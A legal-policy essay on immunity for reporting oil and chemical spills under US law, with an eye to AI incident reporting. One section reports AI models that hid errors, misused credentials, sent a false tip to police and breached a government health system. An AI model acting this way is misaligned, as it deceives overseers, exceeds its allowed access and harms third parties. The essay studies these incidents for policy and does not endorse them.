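# Immunity and reduced penalties for promptly reporting hazardous releases, and their possible use in an international AI incident regime

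## The duty to report a release and what the reporter risks

A company that spills oil or a hazardous chemical in the United States must tell the government at once, even though the report may provide evidence for a fine or prosecution. Two federal statutes impose the main duty. The Clean Water Act covers oil and chemicals that reach water, and the Superfund law of 1980 (the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA) covers hazardous substances that escape into the environment more generally. Because few people volunteer evidence against themselves, lawmakers and regulators have attached both protections and penalties to the duty. Some policy researchers now want similar protections for companies that report accidents with artificial intelligence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends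 trials of safe harbors, which shield reporters from some legal consequences if they meet stated conditions.

Suppose that at two in the morning the night supervisor of a chemical plant finds a storage tank leaking solvent through a cracked valve into a river. If the supervisor reports it now, a response crew will come and the town eight miles downstream will have time to shut its water intake. But the government will also learn when the leak began and who was on duty. The supervisor skipped last month's inspection of that valve, the maintenance log shows the gap, and the company has twice put off replacing the tank. If nobody reports the leak, the town's waterworks may miss it in the morning test. Even if the test shows an odd reading, the waterworks may not be able to tell which of the several plants on that bank caused it.

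### What counts as a release, and who has to call

The Clean Water Act, in the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, defines a discharge to include spilling, leaking, pumping, pouring and dumping, but excludes various discharges that a permit already covers. The amount that triggers the duty to report depends on the substance. For oil, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks at whether the spill leaves a visible sheen, whatever its volume. Other hazardous substances each have a threshold called the reportable quantity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice* provision, the duty begins once that amount has escaped into water within any 24-hour period.

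The person in charge of the site must then phone the National Response Center, a federal hotline, as soon as they learn of the release, according to EPA's *Under CERCLA, who is responsible for reporting releases*. The owner or operator must also report it to state and local emergency bodies under a separate statute, according to EPA's *Under EPCRA, who is responsible for reporting releases*. Several agencies can therefore receive the same facts about one leak.

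Courts have read "immediately" strictly. On a Friday night in late 1973, a pipeline broke at a Kennecott Copper plant in Arizona and spilled 173,800 gallons of diesel oil. Supervisors reached the site on Saturday morning, and one of them smelled oil near the Gila River. They saw patches of oil on the water on Sunday and reported a possible discharge on Monday afternoon. A federal appeals court held that the report was due on Saturday, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Water Act's Oil Spill Notification Rule Survives Constitutional Challenges* (1976) recounts. Under that ruling, the duty can begin when there is good reason to suspect a spill, before anyone has seen a sheen. Another appeals court held that a 15-hour delay was too long.

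"Person in charge" means the individual or company responsible for the vessel or facility, and at one site it can mean both. In *United States v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1972), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a company is in charge of a plant it owns and operates, since it can discover a spill, direct the staff and limit the damage. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carr* (1989) concerned a maintenance foreman at Fort Drum, an army camp in New York, who had workers throw cans of old paint into a pond and later told one of them to cover the cans with earth. He faced 43 counts, and the jury convicted him only on the two for failing to report. The appeals court upheld the convictions, holding that even a supervisor of fairly low rank is in charge if he was in a position to detect, prevent and abate the release. Ordinary workers have no duty to report. EPA's *Person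 in charge for CERCLA release reporting* states that management should designate who reports the release. At the leaking tank, then, the supervisor and the company very likely both have a duty to report.

The government relies on these calls because it has few other ways to learn of a spill in time. The Environmental Law Reporter counted 26,000 navigable bodies of water, besides coastal waters out to 50 miles, far more than federal staff could watch. Oil does more harm the longer it stays in the water, and its source is hard to establish once it is there. The Fifth Circuit added that small discharges might go unnoticed without a duty to report. (The Mobil spill, about 150 barrels, counted as small.) The government does have some other ways to find out, so someone who keeps quiet still risks being caught. By late 1975 the Coast Guard could match a slick off Florida to a particular Liberian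 tanker by chemical sampling, and in the Fort Drum case a worker talked.

### Four things the reporter may have to face

The gravest risk for the supervisor is criminal prosecution. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* lists maximum penalties of one year in prison and $25,000 a day for a first negligent discharge, and three years and $50,000 a day for a first knowing discharge. A skipped inspection could well look like negligence, and letting the leak run after finding it could look like a knowing discharge.

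Civil penalties are fines that a regulator or a civil court imposes without a criminal trial, usually without the government having to prove fault. One class of administrative fine in the U.S. Code can reach $10,000 for each day of violation, up to a total of $125,000, before adjustment for inflation. These sums are modest for a chemical company but much harder to bear for an individual, who can also be liable as the person in charge.

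Clean-up costs and damages can be far larger. *Liability of Corporate Officers Under CERCLA* (2011) explains that liability under the Superfund law is strict, so care is no defense, and joint and several, so one responsible party may have to pay the whole bill and then seek the others' shares from them. The liability also covers damage to natural resources. It falls on owners and operators, which usually means the company, though courts have had to decide when a corporate officer counts as an operator too. The waterworks and the neighbors may also sue for their own losses.

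The last consequence is loss of reputation or licence. Customers leave, insurers raise their prices, and regulators examine the next permit application more closely. The supervisor may lose their job. Nobody can quantify these losses in advance, so it is difficult for any law to offset them.

Unger (1985), in *Compulsory Self-Incrimination and the Oil Spill Statute*, a student comment in a law journal, argued that spills went unreported because of the combination of fines and clean-up bills, and quoted an excavation worker: "Every company I know has accidents and nobody calls the EPA." That is a single anecdote from four decades ago, when the penalties were different. Unger proposed that the government stop punishing accidents and subsidize the clean-up, perhaps with a tax on firms that handle hazardous materials. Courts had defended the fines as a reason to take precautions, and Unger replied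 that no company has an accident on purpose. This reply is weak because a fine can change the choices that lead to an accident, such as the decisions at the invented plant to skip the inspection and keep the old tank. Still, Unger identified a real conflict, since penalties that encourage companies to prevent accidents also discourage them from reporting the ones that happen.

### The privilege against self-incrimination

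The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from compelling a person in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. Mandatory spill reporting is in tension with this protection because the law punishes a supervisor for failing to report a spill, yet what the supervisor must report may be the main fact in a prosecution.

The Supreme Court has allowed some rules of this kind. In the 1960s it struck down laws that made gamblers, drug dealers and members of the Communist Party identify themselves to the authorities. But in *California v. Byers* (1971) it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after a crash and leave their names. Four justices reasoned that drivers in accidents, unlike the earlier groups, are not inherently suspected of crime. Justice Harlan, whose vote decided the case, thought the individual driver's risk of self-incrimination was just as real, but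 weighed it against the state's non-criminal purpose and its need for the information. The Environmental Law Reporter argued that spill reports would pass Harlan's test because their main purpose is quick clean-up, but conceded that a spiller arguably runs a greater risk than a driver, since the spill itself may be the crime. Congress did not rely on that argument and wrote a limited immunity into the statute.

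Even where the privilege against self-incrimination applies, it protects the reporter only in criminal cases. In March 1975 oil escaped from a pit at a drilling site near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached a creek. L. O. Ward, who leased the site, reported the spill to the EPA, which passed the report to the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard fined Ward $500, and a trial court halved the fine, partly because he had been diligent in cleaning up. Ward argued that the government had forced him to incriminate himself, and an appeals court agreed that the fine was punitive enough for the privilege to apply. In *United States v. Ward* (1980) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with Justice Stevens dissenting. The Court said that Congress had called the penalty civil and that only "the clearest proof" of a punitive purpose or effect could override that label. It also found the penalty closer to ordinary damages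 than to a forfeiture for crime. A polluter who reports promptly and cleans up diligently can therefore still be fined on the basis of the report.

Companies cannot invoke the privilege. The Supreme Court held this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), because the state creates a corporation by granting its charter and keeps a right to inspect how the corporation uses it. The privilege protects people from having to choose between confessing, committing perjury and being punished for silence. The rule also has a practical basis, since most of the evidence about what a company did is in its own files. In the tank leak, the supervisor, but not the company, can therefore object on constitutional grounds to the use of the call in a criminal trial. Any protection for the company has to come from a statute or a regulator's policy.

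US law combines three devices to encourage reporting despite these risks. Use immunity and its wider variants limit what prosecutors may do with the report. Penalty reductions lower the fine, sometimes to nothing, for a violator who discloses and corrects the violation. A separate penalty for failing to report is added to any punishment for the release, so that hiding a release is punished more heavily than reporting it. No single protection covers all four consequences. Immunity deals with the criminal trial and penalty reductions mainly with the fine, but neither covers clean-up costs or the loss of customers.

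### AI incidents and the three kinds of reporter

In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, proposes defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have added a category that does not depend on harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own toward a goal, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The most useful definition for a reporting regime is wide enough to cover all of these, so that an AI incident is any event in which an AI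 system causes, or comes close to causing, serious harm or escapes its operator's control.

The developer, like the night supervisor, is often the first to know of such an event. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They involved unreleased models during training and evaluation, and the misbehavior included hiding errors and misusing credentials, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Outsiders had little chance of noticing most of that, though they do catch some incidents. GovAI lists independent researchers, hacked companies and government evaluators among those who have revealed recent cases.

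Sometimes a developer learns of an incident late. A model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police were informed in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Under the spill laws, the duty to report begins when the person in charge learns of the release, so a duty modeled on them would not have prevented most of that delay.

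A frank AI report carries the same danger as the supervisor's call. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor as much as it helps safety. But AI companies face a different mix of risks. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) notes that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other people's computers, because the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent. For now, reputation may be the larger worry. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that after one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health system, the prime minister publicly criticized the company for taking nearly three months to disclose it. Much of that anger was about the delay, so the episode supports reporting early at least as much as it supports keeping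 quiet.

Individuals and companies risk different things when they report. An individual, such as a plant supervisor or an engineer at an AI company, may lose their liberty or job, but has the privilege against self-incrimination. A company faces fines, damages and the loss of its licence or customers, and does not have that privilege. Their interests can also conflict, since the company's report may incriminate the engineer and the engineer's report may ruin the company.

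A state can also be a reporter. Its army or intelligence service may be running the system that fails, or its regulator may be the first to hear from a domestic developer about harm spreading abroad. Governments also hesitate over bad news. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra over the health-system breach, even though Australia was the injured party. A state whose own system had done the damage would have more reason to wait. It risks compensation claims, sanctions, embarrassment and the exposure of military secrets rather than prison, and no prosecutor above it could promise leniency in return for reporting.

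## Use immunity in the Clean Water Act and the Superfund law

Unlike a state that reports on itself, a company or plant supervisor in the United States is subject to prosecutors who can offer terms. When Congress created the duty to report oil spills in 1970, it also limited how prosecutors could use the reports. Courts soon applied that limit to companies as well as people. Congress narrowed the limit in the Clean Water Act in 1990 but left the older, broader wording in the Superfund law. Protection therefore depends on what leaked and on whether a person or a company reported it.

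### Three kinds of immunity

A government that compels someone to give evidence against himself can limit the damage in three ways. Use immunity keeps the compelled statement itself out of the speaker's criminal trial. Derivative-use immunity also keeps out whatever the authorities found by following the statement up. Transactional immunity is a promise not to prosecute the conduct at all, whatever the source of the evidence. (Judges sometimes write "use immunity" when they mean the use and derivative-use kinds together, which can confuse a reader of the older cases.)

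Suppose the supervisor at the leaking tank phones the hotline at ten past two and reports that solvent has been running into the river through a cracked valve since about midnight. Inspectors are at the plant by four o'clock. They photograph the valve, copy the maintenance log, which has a gap from last month, and talk to the other workers on the shift.

If the supervisor has only use immunity, the prosecutor cannot play the recording of the call to a jury. But the prosecutor can still present the photographs, the log and the co-workers' testimony, which may well be enough to convict. Derivative-use immunity would exclude this evidence too, since the inspectors came only because of the call. The prosecutor could still use evidence that didn't come from the call, for instance if a fisherman had complained of the smell at one o'clock and a state inspector was already on the way. Under transactional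 immunity, the supervisor could not be tried over the leak, even if a co-worker turned up a year later with a video of the supervisor ignoring the crack.

Bargains of this sort date back at least to an English gambling statute of 1710, which let the loser sue the winner and required the winner to answer. A winner who admitted the bet and returned the money faced no further punishment. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) and observed that for many offenses, the only people who can give useful testimony are those implicated in the crime. Similarly, when a leak occurs at night on a river bank with several plants, those responsible may be the only people who can identify its source.

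*Kastigar* also settled how much immunity the Fifth Amendment requires. In February 1971, the government called several witnesses before a federal grand jury in California and gave them use and derivative-use immunity. They still refused to answer, and a judge held them in contempt. They argued that the government could compel their testimony only by granting transactional immunity. Their best authority was *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), in which the Court let a witness stay silent because the immunity statute then in force covered only the testimony itself and left prosecutors free to use it to find other evidence against him. The *Counselman* opinion went further, saying that a valid statute must give "absolute immunity against future prosecution". Congress followed that language and made transactional immunity the usual federal form from 1893 until 1970.

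The majority in *Kastigar* held that the sweeping language went further than the Constitution requires. The privilege lets a witness withhold anything that prosecutors could use against him or that could lead them to other usable evidence. A statute that bars both uses protects him as much as silence would, so the government may compel him to speak. Transactional immunity protects him more, because it would also bar a prosecution based entirely on evidence obtained independently of his testimony. Justices Douglas and Marshall dissented.

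The exchange is fair only if prosecutors make no use of the compelled statement, and the accused is badly placed to check. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore put the burden on the government. Once the accused shows that he spoke under immunity, the prosecution must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". The Justice Department's *Derivative Use Immunity*, a page in its manual for prosecutors, sets out the same burden. A trial court took a similar approach in a spill case in September 1972. In a decision printed by the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), it refused to dismiss a pollution charge but ordered a hearing where the government could try to show that its evidence had not come from the defendant's own report to the Coast Guard and the EPA. That is very hard to show if nobody had heard of the spill before the defendant reported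 it.

### The present clause, phrase by phrase

A single paragraph of the U.S. Code, 33 U.S.C. 1321(b)(5), contains the Clean Water Act's duty to report, the penalty for failing to report, and the immunity. The duty falls on "any person in charge", and the statute defines "person" to include firms, corporations and partnerships as well as individuals. That person must "immediately notify the appropriate agency of the United States Government" on learning of a harmful discharge, and the agency must then notify any state that the spill is likely to affect. The notice to states matters to the reporter because states have their own criminal laws.

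Under the immunity provision, the notification "shall not be used against any such natural person in any criminal case", except in prosecutions for perjury or false statements.

The immunity applies to the notification "received pursuant to this paragraph", which is the report that the law requires. If an inspector asks the supervisor two hours after the call why nobody checked the valve in the previous month, the answer may be far more damaging than the call was, and the clause does not clearly cover it. A careful lawyer would tell the supervisor to report the leak fully and then say nothing more without legal advice, even though the response crew may need more information.

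A "natural person" is a human being, as opposed to a company, and "such" refers back to the person in charge. On this wording, an ordinary worker who phones the hotline unprompted has no immunity, even if that worker caused the release. But the phrase is not limited to the person who made the call. If a supervisor reports a release, a plant manager who also counts as a person in charge could argue that prosecutors may not use the supervisor's call against the manager.

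The words "any criminal case" cover far more than prosecutions under the Clean Water Act. In the early cases, the government charged companies under the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which made it a crime to dump refuse in navigable water, and the immunity still applied. But it applies only in criminal cases, and many of the consequences a polluter fears are not criminal.

Because of the exception for perjury and false statements, the immunity does not protect a reporter who lies. Without the exception, a guilty reporter would be safest making a prompt but misleading call. If the supervisor knows that the leak began at ten in the evening but tells the hotline it began at two, prosecutors can play the recording in a trial for the false statement. The general witness-immunity statute at issue in *Kastigar* has the same exception.

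### How companies won the immunity

Until 1990 the clause protected "any such person", without the word "natural", and the courts soon faced the question of whether companies, which have no privilege against self-incrimination, could claim the protection. The clause also barred the use of "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", which gave reporters derivative-use immunity.

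The first appeal concerned the Mobil spill of May 1970. Two control devices failed at the same time at the company's plant near Vanderbilt, Texas, and oil ran from the tanks into Venado Creek. Mobil discovered the spill and had an employee notify the Coast Guard, which had not known about it. The Coast Guard investigated, and the local federal prosecutor charged Mobil under the 1899 act using only evidence from that investigation. A court convicted and fined the company.

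The government conceded that the clause would normally bar such evidence, but denied that it covered a corporation. It argued that Congress had added the immunity to stop people from refusing to report on Fifth Amendment grounds, and that a corporation did not need immunity because it cannot refuse on those grounds. The government also pointed to committee reports suggesting that Congress had foremen and supervisors in mind.

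The Fifth Circuit answered that the committee reports discussed a House bill that referred to "individuals in charge", whereas Congress enacted "persons in charge" and defined persons to include corporations. It reasoned that those who must report also get the immunity. The government had itself prosecuted companies for failing to report, so it could hardly deny that a company that did report was a person in charge. The court's main objection was that the government had overlooked one of the clause's two purposes. Besides heading off constitutional objections, immunity "provides a valuable incentive for disclosure in the first instance", and that reason applies to a company whether or not it has the privilege. The court reversed the conviction.

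Two years later the Sixth Circuit followed in *United States v. Republic Steel Corporation* (1974). Coal tar had spilled from a Republic Steel plant into the Mahoning River in August 1972. The government admitted that its whole case came from the company's notice and from following it up, and the trial judge threw out the evidence and the charge. On appeal the government refined its argument, saying that the immunity existed to encourage supervisory staff who might otherwise hesitate to report a spill, and that giving it to companies would in effect repeal the 1899 act.

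The Sixth Circuit replied that prosecutors could still use the 1899 act whenever they had other evidence. It added that where the source of a spill becomes harder to trace over time, a company without immunity has a reason to say nothing and wait. Congress had also amended the law since the Mobil ruling without changing this wording, which the judges took as a sign that it accepted the ruling.

The government was right that the supervisor is the one who hesitates to report a spill. But the company tells supervisors whom to call first and later judges whether they were right to call the government. If a report can be used to convict the company, the company has a motive to delay it, even when the law fully protects the person who makes it. The courts' reading removed that motive, but it also let some companies escape a criminal fine for spills they might have been required to report anyway,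 under threat of prosecution. Neither court had any figures on how often companies reported, with or without immunity.

### What Congress removed in 1990

The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, passed the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, overturned both rulings. It inserted the word "natural" before "person", which removed the immunity for companies. It also deleted the phrase about exploitation, so individuals were protected only against use of the report itself. Companies still had to report, because the definition of "person" did not change.

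The negotiators who reconciled the House and Senate bills knew they were narrowing the immunity. Their report, reproduced in EPA's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990), states that the change "would eliminate all use immunity" for notifications by anyone other than a natural person and would eliminate derivative-use immunity for natural persons. The report gives no reason for the change and doesn't discuss it further.

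The change's place in the bill suggests a reason. It appears among provisions for harsher penalties, between a longer prison term for failing to report and larger fines for the spill itself. Before 1990, a person in charge who failed to report risked one year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The negotiators' report describes a new maximum of three years for a first offense and five for a later one, and the U.S. Code now sets a maximum of five years for any offense. Congress may have decided to rely more on penalties and less on immunity to get people to report. It may also have been thinking of the tanker's captain, who had invoked the old clause by December 1989, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *State of Alaska v. Hazelwood* (1993). Both explanations are guesses. The bill met little dissent that might have prompted Congress to explain the change, and it passed the Senate 99 to 0 and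 the House 360 to 0.

Alaska's rules kept more protection than Congress left in the federal ones. *Immunity Through Reporting Oil Spills* (1995), a student note in a law journal, quotes the state's regulation as it stood in 1993. In a criminal action over the discharge, the regulation barred the use of information "directly obtained" by following up on the report against any natural person who made it. Individuals therefore kept at least part of the derivative-use immunity, while companies had no protection, as under the federal text.

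The 1990 amendment greatly reduced the protection that the supervisor at the tank gets from the promise of immunity. Under the old text, the photographs, the log and the co-workers' statements would have been inadmissible unless the government could show an independent source, whereas under the present text only the words of the call are inadmissible. Those words are often the least useful part of the case, because inspectors can establish that the valve leaked by examining it. The call may still matter for proving when the supervisor knew of the leak, and therefore whether the supervisor let it continue.

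### Whether the narrower clause satisfies the Fifth Amendment

The present clause looks very much like the statute that failed in *Counselman*, which excluded compelled statements but let prosecutors use them to find other evidence. The Court held in 1892 that such a statute could not replace the privilege. In *Kastigar*, it upheld the later statute because that one also covered derivative evidence. A judge could not easily read derivative-use immunity back into the present clause, because the negotiators' report plainly describes the removal of that immunity.

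All of this assumes that the supervisor has a privilege against self-incrimination for immunity to replace. The drivers in *California v. Byers* had to give their names even though the state offered them no immunity. If the law treats a spill report like a driver's name, Congress could give people who report spills as little protection as it liked.

Yet the lawyers who made that comparison in the 1970s were defending a statute that still barred derivative evidence. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, Congress had included the immunity to "mitigate the constitutional problems" of compulsory reporting, and lawyers at that time thought the strongest remaining objection was to the use of reports for civil penalties. Now that the statute no longer bars derivative evidence, the individual faces a greater risk in a criminal trial, and a judge weighing that risk against the public need for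 the report has more reason to favor the reporter.

If a court did find the clause too narrow, the obvious remedy would be the one in *Counselman*, where the witness won the right to say nothing. A supervisor with that right could let the solvent run past the town's water intake without committing the offense of failing to report. A court could instead require the report and hold that the Fifth Amendment itself keeps evidence derived from it out of the supervisor's trial, whatever the statute provides. That would roughly restore the pre-1990 rule for individuals but give companies no protection. It seems the likelier outcome because officials would still be warned of the spill.

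Most lawyers who have criticized the narrowing have done so on practical grounds. *Immunity Through Reporting Oil Spills* argues that narrowing the immunity undermines the goal of timely notice, and that the act does not settle which exceptions to it apply. The paper proposes an amendment that would bar prosecutors from using a report unless they proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that they had discovered the discharge through a pre-existing independent source. In the tank example, a fisherman's complaint at one o'clock would count as such a source, but a test at the waterworks the following morning would not.

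*Prosecution of Maritime Environmental Crimes Versus OPA-90's Priority for Response* (2001) describes the same dilemma as ships' crews face it: they must report and cooperate, though prosecutors may use the evidence against them. It argues from the legislative history that Congress ranked clean-up and prevention above criminal prosecution. That is probably true of the 1990 act as a whole, most of which deals with response plans, equipment and compensation. It fits less well with the paragraph on reporting, where Congress both lengthened the prison term and reduced the immunity.

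### Ward, and why the immunity stops at civil penalties

The immunity has always been limited to "any criminal case". In the 1970s, polluters tried to extend it to the automatic fine for a spill by arguing that the fine was in fact a criminal punishment. If it was, the old clause would have barred the government from using their reports to impose it.

In *United States v. LeBeouf Bros. Towing Co., Inc* (1974), a trial court in Louisiana accepted the argument, calling the fine "unmistakably a criminal penalty". The Fifth Circuit reversed in 1976, in *United States v. Le Beouf Bros. Towing Co*. It had read the clause broadly four years earlier to give Mobil immunity, but was unwilling to do so again. Congress had written "criminal" in one paragraph and "civil penalty" in the next, and the judges thought it must have intended the distinction.

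The Fourth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Allied Towing Corporation* (1978). Over about a year, Allied had reported petroleum spills, or had others report them, and received 14 penalties totaling $12,500. It admitted every spill. The court held that the statutory immunity did not apply to a civil penalty and that Allied, as a corporation, had no constitutional privilege to invoke. Judge Widener joined the opinion but warned that the answer might be different for an individual.

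L. O. Ward, whom the Coast Guard had fined $500 for the Oklahoma spill he reported, was such an individual. He did business as L. O. Ward Oil & Gas Operations but leased the drilling site himself, so he could claim the privilege that Allied lacked. The Tenth Circuit's ruling in his favor left the federal appeals courts divided until the Supreme Court resolved the split in 1980, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Settles Circuit Split* (1980) recounts.

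Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, thought the civil label carried more weight because criminal penalties appeared in the paragraph just before it. The lower courts had used a list of seven considerations from an earlier case, *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez*, to test whether the penalty was too punitive for that label. They include whether the sanction depends on a guilty state of mind, whether it promotes retribution and deterrence, and whether it looks excessive for any other purpose it might serve. The U.S. Supreme Court found that only one of the seven helped Ward, which was that the conduct was already a crime under the 1899 act. It gave this little weight because Congress may attach both a civil and a criminal sanction to the same act.

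As a fallback, Ward relied on *Boyd v. United States*, a nineteenth-century customs case in which the Court had applied the privilege against self-incrimination to the forfeiture of smuggled goods because the proceeding was "quasi-criminal". The majority answered that later decisions had narrowed *Boyd* and that the seizure of goods bears no relation to the harm done, whereas a spill penalty resembles damages. It also thought it would be very odd to treat the same penalty as criminal for self-incrimination and civil for everything else.

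Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the result but was less dismissive of Ward's case. According to a summary of *United States v. Ward*, he was persuaded because the sanction was only money, the money went into a revolving fund that paid for cleaning up spills, and the chance of an excessive penalty was remote.

Justice Stevens dissented, though he called the case close. He would have asked whether the liability was really criminal and, if so, whether the government compelled the report in order to impose that liability or for some other valid purpose. He saw the penalty as retribution for causing the spill, because the statute had separate provisions for recovering clean-up costs. He accepted that the government could require reports merely to help it clean up spills and monitor the waterways. But the Coast Guard had to impose a penalty in every case, which convinced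 him that the report worked as a compelled confession.

The dissent's objection to treating the fine as a kind of damages is a good one. Blackmun's point about the revolving fund only partly meets it, because a fine set by the gravity of the violation and the size of the business does not depend on the cost of the clean-up. Congress has since changed the law in ways that weaken one half of the dissent and strengthen the other. Under the present U.S. Code the agencies "may" impose the administrative penalty but no longer have to, so it is no longer automatic. But the penalties are much larger. The maximum in Ward's day was $5,000 for each offense. Congress raised it in 1978 to $50,000, or $250,000 for willful negligence or misconduct. The 1990 act allowed courts to impose up to $25,000 a day or $1,000 a barrel, and for gross negligence at least $100,000 and as much as $3,000 a barrel. A spill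 of 150 barrels, like Mobil's, could therefore bring a penalty of $150,000, or $450,000 if the company had been grossly negligent. The 1990 negotiators also described the civil penalty as mainly an incentive to reduce human error, which sounds more like deterrence than compensation. Even so, a polluter would need "the clearest proof" to overcome the civil label, and few are likely to have it.

The government can use the two o'clock call to support a fine and to help recover the cost of the clean-up, and the clause does not stop the waterworks from using the call in its own lawsuit. All of this was also true before 1990. Since then the clause has not protected companies in criminal cases either, so a company that reports under the Clean Water Act today gets no protection from the clause.

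### The wider Superfund clause

The Superfund law has its own duty to report, punishment for failing to report, and immunity, in 42 U.S.C. 9603(b). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties* provision for Superfund reports, 40 CFR 302.7, repeats the immunity in almost the same words the Clean Water Act used before 1990. The immunity protects "any such person" and covers the notification and "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", with the same exception for perjury and false statements. If courts follow the reasoning in the Mobil case, a company can claim this immunity too.

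Congress has used the narrow form elsewhere. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement to notify Coast Guard of release of objects*, 33 U.S.C. 1232b, anyone who knows that a vessel or facility has released an object that obstructs navigation must notify the Coast Guard's department and the Army. This duty is wider than the one for spills because it applies to everyone who knows of the release, not only those in charge. The protection is tied more closely to the person who reports, since prosecutors may not use an individual's notification against "such individual". The section has no provision on evidence found by following up the notification.

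| Rule | Who can claim the immunity | Evidence found by following up the report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, 1970 to 1990 | Any person in charge, companies included | Barred |
| Clean Water Act since 1990 | Human beings in charge | Allowed |
| Superfund law | Any person in charge, probably companies included | Barred |
| Obstructions to navigation | The individual who reports | Allowed |
| Alaska's regulation in 1993 | The individual who reports | Barred if directly obtained |

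The Superfund law does not treat petroleum as a hazardous substance, so someone who reports an oil spill has only the narrow immunity clause in the Clean Water Act, while someone who reports a leak of toxic solvent into the ground has the wider clause in the Superfund law. It is hard to think of a policy reason for giving the second person more protection. The most likely explanation is that the 1990 law was a response to a tanker accident, and its drafters were working on the oil-spill statute and left the Superfund law alone.

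The leak at the invented plant falls under both statutes. Every substance designated as hazardous under the Clean Water Act also counts as hazardous under the Superfund law, and one call to the National Response Center can satisfy both reporting duties. If prosecutors then charge the company with polluting the river, its lawyers can cite the Superfund clause, which bars evidence derived from the call in "any criminal case" and makes no exception for Clean Water Act cases. Prosecutors can reply that the call was also a Clean Water Act notification, and that Congress deliberately removed the company's immunity for those in 1990. The wording seems to favor the company, since permission to use a report under one statute does not obviously cancel a prohibition in another. But a court might well hesitate to let the older Superfund clause undo the 1990 amendment for every chemical spill. Prosecutors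 who wanted to avoid the argument would look for evidence that did not depend on the call.

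## The Exxon Valdez case and evidence that would have surfaced anyway

Alaska's prosecutors had to look for evidence that would have surfaced anyway after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, because the captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had reported the spill himself. Hazelwood argued that everything the state knew about his conduct came from his radio call. The state replied that he had a separate duty to report the grounding, and that the Coast Guard would soon have found the ship without his help. The courts took nine years to resolve the case, and they applied the wider immunity clause that the Clean Water Act contained before 1990.

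### The radio call and the charges

The Exxon Valdez left port on the evening of March 23, loaded with crude oil for California. At about half past eleven, Hazelwood got permission to leave his traffic lane to avoid ice, then turned the helm over to the third mate and went to his cabin. Just after midnight the tanker struck Bligh Reef, and eleven million gallons of oil eventually spilled into Prince William Sound. About twenty minutes after the grounding, Hazelwood radioed the Coast Guard that he was "hard aground" off the reef and "evidently leaking some oil". The state accepted this as immediate notice, although *Immunity Through Reporting Oil Spills* recounts that he had first spent fifteen minutes trying to force the ship free.

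Investigators reached the bridge before four in the morning. They smelled alcohol on Hazelwood's breath, asked him what had gone wrong, and later that morning took blood and urine samples. The state charged him about a week after the spill. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that by the time of the trial he faced a felony charge of criminal mischief and three misdemeanors: operating a vessel while intoxicated, reckless endangerment and negligent discharge of oil.

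Hazelwood asked the court to dismiss the case. He swore that he knew the law required his call and believed nobody could prosecute him for a spill he reported. The state conceded that its evidence came from the investigation his call had set off. Under *Kastigar*, the state therefore had to prove that it also had a wholly independent source for that evidence. Prosecutors had tried to protect the case by screening out information about the day of the spill before it reached the lawyers who went before the grand jury. But they set up the screen only after three weeks, when the investigation was almost complete. Hazelwood's lawyer objected to this delay at the hearing recorded in the Alaska Superior Court's *State of Alaska vs Joseph Hazelwood* (1989), and added that the state had filed charges before working out what immunity he had.

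### Two duties in one sentence

A separate Coast Guard regulation required a ship's master to report a grounding and offered no immunity. The state therefore argued that Hazelwood's message contained two reports, a protected one about leaking oil and an unprotected one about the grounding. Coast Guard officers testified that they would have investigated a grounding in the same way even if nobody had mentioned oil.

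The trial judge, Karl Johnstone of the Alaska Superior Court, agreed. He reasoned that the two duties served different purposes, since polluting is generally a crime and running aground generally isn't. He thought it didn't matter that only a few seconds separated the two statements.

The prosecutor had admitted that, under this argument, a captain whose ship was both aground and leaking would have to wonder whether reporting the grounding might forfeit his immunity for the spill. But the prosecutor thought this would be rare, because many spills happen while a ship is loading or unloading. The defense answered that Congress can't have wanted a captain to report a leak while refusing to say who he was, where he was or how he got there. It also warned that a creative prosecutor could nearly always find some other reporting duty.

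Both of Alaska's appeal courts sided with Hazelwood on this point. In *Hazelwood v. State* (1992), the Alaska Court of Appeals relied on Coast Guard rules that apparently nobody had shown to Johnstone. Those rules required a spill report to include the ship's position and relevant details of its condition, so the grounding was part of the report. The Alaska Supreme Court reached the same result in 1993 based on the statute's purpose, reasoning that officials cannot start to contain a spill unless they know where it is. It added that one part of a single radio transmission cannot be "wholly independent" of another.

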